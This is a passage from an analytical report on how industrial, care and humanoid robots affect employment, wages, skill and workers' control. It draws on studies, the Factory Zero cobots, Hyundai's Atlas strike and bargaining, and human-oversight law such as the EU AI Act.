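When the studies are pooled, the average effect of robots on employment and wages is close to zero. *Will robots replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) combined 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19. It found that researchers had been more likely to publish estimates showing negative effects, especially for wages, and that little effect remained after correcting for this. *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider,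 2023) also found an average wage effect close to zero in more than 2,000 estimates.

These meta-analyses count against the prediction that industrial robots would cause mass unemployment. They are less informative about any particular place because they combine gains at Spanish firms with losses in US commuting zones, and new jobs in Spain don't compensate US workers who lose theirs.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

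In nursing homes, unlike in factories, robots usually assist carers. Some monitor residents in bed and alert staff if one gets up, and others help lift residents or support them while they walk. Homes with more money or better managers might both buy more robots and hire more staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, therefore used differences in the subsidies that Japanese prefectures offered for care robots.

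They found that robots increased employment, mainly of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to retain staff. However, regular nurses' monthly wages fell. The researchers think this reflects a lighter workload, possibly with fewer night shifts. Nurses who need the money may not welcome the change.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), a later study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes over time and again found that employment and retention rose when homes adopted robots, especially monitoring robots. Carers spent more of their time on tasks that need human contact. Homes with robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying in one position for too long. These are associations, and homes that buy robots may also be improving their care in other ways.

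Japanese nursing homes have trouble finding staff, and regulations set a minimum number of carers per resident. Both make it hard to replace carers with robots. The same machines might reduce employment in a country with more applicants and no staffing rule. The studies therefore support the claim that robots can complement carers, but not that they always will.

### Meaning, autonomy and skill in the work that remains

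People who keep their jobs may find them less satisfying. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in their industries. Where robot use increased, people reported less meaningful work, less autonomy and poorer relationships with colleagues, but on average they felt no less competent.

The changes were small. When the number of robots per worker doubled, meaningfulness and autonomy each fell by about 1%. For someone who rates their autonomy at 70 out of 100, that is less than one point. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so the expected fall would be about 3%.

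An average this small could hide a large loss for some people. Workers with repetitive, monotonous tasks accounted for the drop in autonomy, while working with computers or dealing with other people offered some protection. The surveys did not record whether each person worked with a robot or what that robot did. A welder who now programs a robot and a packer who must keep up with one may count as equally exposed. The study therefore can't show whether collaboration is better for autonomy than working near fenced robots.

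The effects on mental health differ between countries. Gihleb and colleagues found fewer injuries where robots were more common, but mental health problems and deaths from drugs or alcohol rose in parts of the US more exposed to robots. In Germany, they found no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life. German factory workers mostly kept their jobs, so a plausible explanation is that losing work, or fearing its loss, does more harm than working with robots, although the study did not test this directly.

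Robots can also take away the work through which people learn. For *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2019) observed surgery and interviewed staff at US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee has to help. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control all the instruments from the console, and the trainees Beane studied often spent most of the operation watching. Only a minority became skilled, partly by practising with little supervision or specialising earlier than their programmes intended.

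Surgeons have nearly absolute control over a surgical robot, but that doesn't guarantee that the next generation of surgeons will know how to control it. Hospitals could protect training by reserving parts of each operation for trainees, though this would slow the procedure. In German factories, by contrast, workers who stayed often moved into jobs that demanded more skill. Whether people gain or lose skills depends partly on whether their employer creates new tasks for them and gives them time to learn.

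### Fifty cobots at Factory Zero

A cobot can displace a worker as easily as a fenced robot can. At KAM, a Michigan manufacturer that Michigan Public (2019) visited, a cobot called Joey worked beside two people on a job that used to take three. Kevin Beckman of KAM acknowledged that Joey had taken a job but said the operator had moved to another part of the business. If KAM was short of staff, as many cobot buyers were at the time, perhaps nobody was worse off.

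The large employment studies can't show whether this is typical, because they use counts of robots by industry that don't separate cobots from other robots. The US data also end before cobots became common. A study of cobots alone would have to follow the workers who left the workstation as well as those who stayed.

General Motors' Factory Zero, an electric-vehicle plant in Detroit, shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* more than 1,000 workers reports that by June 2026 the company had installed about 50 cobots, which work beside people and attach body panels and other parts to vehicles. The sequence of events makes it unlikely that the robots replaced the workers, although the headline suggests they did.

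GM had already furloughed 3,400 workers at the plant in the summer of 2025. In October, it said it would bring back about 2,200 of them in January 2026, when the plant would restart on one shift, according to Bloomberg's *GM Temporarily Cuts 5,500 Workers Amid EV Pressure* (2025). The other 1,200 or so would be laid off indefinitely. The numbers in the United Auto Workers' *GM Chairpersons Report November 2025* (2025), a report to union members, match those GM confirmed to WXYZ, a Detroit television station.

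GM blamed slower adoption of electric vehicles and changing regulation. This explanation is credible because a $7,500 federal tax credit for new electric vehicles had expired on 30 September. *GM lays off 1,700 workers at plants in Michigan and Ohio* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that GM also announced cuts at an Ohio battery plant on the day it confirmed the Detroit layoffs.

A separate, temporary layoff of about 1,300 workers followed in the spring, when GM stopped production until 13 April because of weak demand (Ellichipuram, 2026, *General Motors extends idle period at Detroit EV plant*). Some reporting on the cobots mentions only this shutdown, although the union's main complaint is about the workers on indefinite layoff.

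The cobots are also unlikely to have caused the layoffs, because each of the 50 would have had to replace 24 people to account for the 1,200 lost jobs. Even if each replaced one person on each of two shifts, they would account for only 100 of those jobs.

Those 100 jobs still matter if demand recovers. Suppose the plant would once have recalled all 1,200 people to run a second shift. With the cobots in place, it might need only 1,100. The other 100 would not be recalled, even though nobody lost a job on the day a cobot arrived.

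In the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*, Andrew Bergman, a laid-off worker and union organiser, blames the layoffs on GM's decision to build luxury electric vehicles. He accuses the company of using the layoffs to install cobots that could take away future work. James Cotton, president of the local union, says GM should bring members back instead of adding cobots. He also worries about safety, because the plant's other robots are mostly behind barriers and one of the cobots recently malfunctioned.

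GM says it is installing the cobots to improve safety and ergonomics while keeping the plant flexible and competitive. Robots can do all of this and still reduce the number of people needed. GM's statement includes no figures for injuries avoided or for staffing at the affected workstations. The best evidence of the cobots' effect on jobs would be staffing per vehicle before and after the installation, for the same models and a similar production volume. Changes in the plant's total headcount would also reflect weak sales.

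Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, estimates that the hours of labour needed to build a vehicle have fallen by 50 to 70% since the 1980s, according to Carscoops. At a 60% reduction, a carmaker would have to sell two and a half times as many vehicles to keep its total hours of labour the same. Automation is only one reason for the decline, since carmakers also simplified their designs and bought more parts from suppliers.

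### Humanoids in car factories

Carmakers are also testing humanoid robots, which could in principle take over tasks designed for people without much change to the factory. The results so far come from narrow tasks. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that BMW tested Figure AI's robots for 11 months at its Spartanburg, South Carolina, factory. The robots loaded over 90,000 pieces of sheet metal and contributed to more than 30,000 cars before Figure retired them.

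Figure put the running time at about 1,250 hours, which works out at a less impressive 72 parts an hour. A full-time employee would work more than 1,250 hours in 11 months. The pilot showed that a humanoid could repeat one task on a working production line, but the totals don't show how many people it replaced or how much time engineers spent looking after it.

BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, has said humanoids are still slower than people. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* describes another trial at Spartanburg, of a Figure robot that moves components from containers into trolleys. Mercedes is testing humanoids for sorting and handling components. Hyundai, whose plans led to a dispute with its workers, wants robots to organise parts for the people who assemble its cars.

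BMW is testing a humanoid robot called AEON, made by Hexagon, at its plant in Leipzig, Germany. BMW says it wants to relieve employees and improve their working conditions, but King (2026), in *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots*, notes that the robots are less autonomous than people might assume. A robot that still depends on people may create some work, though not necessarily for the person whose task it takes over.

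Some of the best figures from outside the carmakers are for Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics. It has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. At sites belonging to the car-parts maker Schaeffler, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98% accuracy, according to Agility's filing with the US financial regulator. If that means it moved 98% of the containers correctly, it made mistakes with around 500. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a person takes to fix each mistake. Employers pay about $500,000 to join Agility's trial programme.

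Robot makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than the 18,500 shipped in all of 2025. Sellers cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that about 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data, and the other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work. IDC's real-world share for 2025 was 16%, which would be roughly 3,000 robots. In total, about 10,500 humanoids went into real-world work over the 18 months, but some may have stopped working since, and the figures don't measure how much useful work each robot does.

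By comparison, factories install more than 500,000 conventional industrial robots a year. Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that humanoids are worth the expense when simpler machines can do many of the same repetitive jobs. GM is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in regular production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

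## Surveys, union bargaining and laws on human control

Employment statistics show what happened to workers after robots arrived, but not whether they wanted the robots or had a say in the decision. In surveys, people can answer these questions directly, but they give up nothing by answering. Strikes are stronger evidence of what workers want, because strikers give up wages to pursue it.

### Four ways to run a household robot

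In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) showed 21 people a video of a household robot and asked them to imagine using four versions of it. The first was fully autonomous and ran on the manufacturer's program. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations and then did them by itself. A hired professional steered the third from a distance, and the user steered the fourth.

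For each version, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5 on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They then fitted a model, which predicts a sense of agency of 3.365 when the user steers the robot. The prediction is 0.865 lower if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 lower if a third party programs or operates it. If both are true, both reductions apply, but 0.980 is added back.

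| Version | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| User steers it | 3.365 | 3.37 |
| User teaches it, then it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.50 |
| Manufacturer programs it, then it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.48 |
| Hired professional steers it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.37 |

The 0.980 is an interaction term that corrects for the overlap between the two losses. Without it, the fully autonomous robot would have a predicted rating of about 0.5, below the bottom of the scale. People who have already handed control to a company or an operator apparently lose little more when the robot acts by itself. The ratings of the two third-party robots did not differ significantly.

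Yang and colleagues stress that a third party lowers the sense of agency more than autonomy does. The difference is large for steered robots. Between the two autonomous robots, however, the third party lowers the score by 1.02 points, only slightly more than the 0.87-point drop that autonomy causes for a user who teaches the robot. They also write that a robot taught by its user "highly preserved" the sense of agency, which is too strong a description for a predicted score of 2.5, below the scale's midpoint of 3.

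Participants who said they trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher. That increase would bring the professionally steered robot to about 2.6, level with the robot the user had taught.

People's preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they favoured the two autonomous robots, and more than a third worried about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing the address on their packages. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Steering it themselves was also the most common first choice for feeding the dog or playing board games with a sick mother. For these tasks, 43% ranked the robot they had taught above the one steered by a professional. The rest preferred the professional, some because they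 wanted a human involved.

The participants were reacting to descriptions of a robot rather than to experience of living with one. Someone recovering from surgery may find it harder than they imagined to steer a robot to the medicine. The researchers recruited the 21 participants at an American university. Eighteen were women, and all were between 18 and 34.

Some participants said that deciding to buy and use the robot would increase their sense of agency, no matter who operated it. Employees rarely make that decision, because their employer chooses the robot, and someone else usually programs it. These participants gave their lowest ratings to similar arrangements.

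### What workers tell surveys

Workers in larger surveys nevertheless view robots fairly favourably. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More of them saw potential benefits than potential harms from robots and AI for their safety, pay and autonomy. People whose jobs involved solving complex problems, or who felt valued by their employer, were more likely to see benefits.

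The survey also included an experiment, in which the prospect of a financial incentive improved workers' opinion of automation, but the prospect of more input into how it would be used had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the view that workers mainly want a say. One possible explanation is that money is definite, whereas an employer can listen to workers' input and then ignore it.

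A Eurobarometer survey on AI and the future of work, published by the European Commission in 2025, found that 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively. In the same survey, 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Many of those who viewed the technology positively therefore also wanted it managed carefully.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own occupations, on a scale from 1 (the AI does everything) to 5 (the task depends on a person throughout). In 47 of 104 occupations, workers most often wanted level 3, an equal partnership. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. The study covers software agents doing computer work, where a person can usually check a draft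 before sending it. It offers little guidance on robots that lift, carry or weld, because checking a robot arm's movement after it has happened is too late to stop it.

### A strike vote at Hyundai

Early in 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on its production lines. Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea, which has almost 40,000 members, replied that it would refuse any deployment without an agreement, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026).

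By June, the union's formal demand had changed to "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", as quoted by Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. A job guarantee would let Hyundai install as many robots as it liked, provided nobody lost work because of them. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, says the workers also wanted a say in how automation reaches the production line. The union's other demands included a bonus pool of 30% of the previous year's net profit and a later retirement age.

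On 24 June, 34,371 members voted to authorise a strike. Some reports gave this as 92% and others as 86%, because they measured support against different totals. According to 양 (2026), *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*, 37,348 of the 39,668 members voted, so support was 92% of votes cast and 86.65% of the membership.

이데일리's *[속보]현대차 노조, 파업 투표 92% 찬성…전년비 1.1%p 높아* (2026) puts support in the previous year's strike vote at 90.93%, before Hyundai had announced its Atlas plan. Members seem to authorise strikes by about this margin whatever the main dispute is, so the 92% should not be read as a vote on robots.

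### What the strikes cost

Partial strikes at Hyundai Motor began on 13 July. A week earlier, 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) had reported that the company and its union were close to a special accord on consulting the union about AI, electric-vehicle plants and batteries. If so, much of the strike was about other issues. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers among the disagreements, and does not list robots. But Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, counts robotics among the key issues that delayed a deal.

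Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in total, including Hyundai's first full-day strike in ten years, on 21 August. Because the factories run two shifts, this disrupted the lines for about 120 hours. Average base pay is 40.45 million won a year, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026). Assuming a 40-hour week, each striker gave up about 1.2 million won ($870) in base pay. The workers also refused extra shifts, so they probably lost more.

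Estimates of Hyundai's own losses appear to conflict. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry sources for 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. Lee's article of the same day puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won. Spread over 55,200 vehicles, the first figure is 42 million won ($30,000) per vehicle and the second is 18 million ($13,000). The first is a plausible average price for a new Hyundai and the second is too low, so 2.3 trillion is probably the better estimate. The lower figure may be a cautious minimum or an earlier count. Lost profit would be smaller than lost sales, because Hyundai did not pay for parts it never used and plans to make up some of the production.

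### What the union got

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. Members approved it on 31 August, with 19,183 of 31,166 votes (61.6%) in favour. Turnout fell from 94% in June to 79%, so only 48% of all members voted for the deal.

On robots, Hyundai agreed to share its progress on new businesses and technologies openly with the union. According to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters report based on the agreement, the two sides will also discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. Neither promise lets the union refuse a robot. The union also accepted that robotics is essential to the company's competitiveness, a major change from its position at the start of the year.

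Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. That is about 1.3% of the union's membership. The company promised only to hire these workers, so its workforce will still shrink if more than 500 people retire or leave. 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, notes that Hyundai is also preparing to redeploy many workers while it rebuilds a plant and a production line. Hyundai may have needed some of the new workers anyway.

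The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, considers these promises worthless and says Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in the past decade. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, interpret the deal more favorably, as a compromise between the speed of automation and job security. However, there is little sign that Hyundai has slowed its automation plans. In October, 설 (2026), in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*, reported that the group still planned to deploy about 25,000 Atlas robots, starting with repetitive and dangerous tasks. The first are due in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't bargain.

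Information could still be useful to the union if it comes early enough. A year's notice that Atlas will take over a workstation would give the union time to negotiate over the people who work there, but it could do very little with a week's notice. The published terms don't say how early Hyundai has to share its plans.

The union and management are also reviewing a fixed monthly salary for Hyundai's production workers, meant to protect incomes as AI and robots spread (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*). It would help people whose hours fall but who keep their jobs. Experts worry that it could weaken productivity. The August agreement left it for later discussion.

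The workers settled for higher pay and a promise of talks. This fits the nine-country survey, where money improved opinions of automation and input did not, but it does not show that the workers cared more about money than about control. The settlement also depended on what Hyundai refused to give. Hyundai raised its base-pay offer from 80,000 to 100,000 won a month, a cost it could calculate. The cost of a permanent job guarantee would have been much harder to estimate. The strike covered a whole package of demands, so nobody can tell how many of the 60 hours the workers would have given up for the robot demand alone.

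### Dockworkers and American carworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. In February 2025, its members ratified a six-year contract that raises wages by about 62% and continues to prohibit fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machines that work without human interaction. The union had also opposed semi-automated equipment, but the contract allows it under conditions that protect jobs.

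The dockworkers' union was probably in a stronger position than Hyundai's workers because a port can't move. Hyundai can introduce its robots in Georgia first, but cargo for New York has few other ways in if dockworkers along the whole coast stop work. However, a ban on machines without human interaction doesn't set how many people must work with them. One person in an office could supervise several cranes without breaking the ban, so the staffing conditions matter as much as the ban itself.

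In its 2023 negotiations with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, the United Auto Workers tried to turn higher productivity into free time by demanding a 32-hour week for 40 hours' pay. It didn't get the shorter week, but it won the right to strike over plant closures. That gives the union some power over a company's largest decisions, though not over the installation of cobots such as those at Factory Zero.

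### The employers' case

Hyundai's managers say they need advanced technology to stay competitive. The company's operating profit fell by 30.8% in the first quarter of 2026 after the US imposed tariffs, and Chinese carmakers are growing quickly. An open-ended job guarantee would commit Hyundai to a payroll regardless of how many cars it sold. Port employers argue that semi-automated cranes let them handle more cargo on the same land.

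Some evidence also supports them. In the Spanish and French studies, manufacturers that adopted robots gained workers while their competitors lost them, so a union that blocks robots may save jobs now but lose them to a rival later. A veto would also give current employees power over people who have no vote, such as customers and young people looking for their first job.

These are good arguments against an unlimited veto, but they don't show that employers should decide alone. German industry adopted many more robots per worker than American industry, even though German law gives elected works councils a say over some workplace technology. Workers also bear costs that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as lower earnings for those who have to leave their plant.

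### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Most people who work with robots have no contract clause about robots, so their control over them depends on the law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

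The act counts some management software as high-risk, including AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A robot that assigned jobs based on how fast each person had worked could count as high-risk even if it never touched anyone.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as managing workers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

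Article 14 sets sensible requirements for what an overseer needs, but a law can't make people attentive, and in the circuit-board experiment trying hard was not enough. A company could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, yet still assign them too many machines to watch. Regulators would learn more by planting errors and measuring how often overseers catch them than by checking that there is a stop button.

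### Stopping a robot and deciding whether to use it

Article 14 of the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both give people power over systems that are already in use. Under the Machinery Regulation, the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it. Workers have fewer rights over an employer's decision to buy the machine. The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it doesn't require their consent.

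German law generally requires an employer to get the works council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A robot with cameras that records how quickly people work would probably qualify. The council could then negotiate over what the robot records and who sees it, though this is not a general right to keep robots out.

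A person can have either right without the other. A worker beside an Atlas robot might have an emergency stop within reach but no say in whether Atlas takes over the next workstation. The buyer of the fully autonomous robot in Yang and colleagues' survey would have chosen to bring it into their home, but couldn't turn it off while they were out because the only off switch was on the robot.

Laws that require a person in an autonomous truck affect both whether the truck replaces a worker and who controls it. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human safety operator in autonomous trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's regulators already had the power to set safety rules for these vehicles.

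These bills called for an operator in every truck to take over in an emergency. Because paying that operator removes much of the saving from automation, a requirement meant to let a person stop the truck could also lead companies not to use driverless trucks at all.

The safety argument for a law requiring one operator per truck depends on whether the operator would notice a hazard in time, and Uber's operator in Tempe did not. The jobs argument is simpler, since the law would preserve about one job per truck for as long as it lasts. But the work may change from driving to watching the road for hours in case the software fails.
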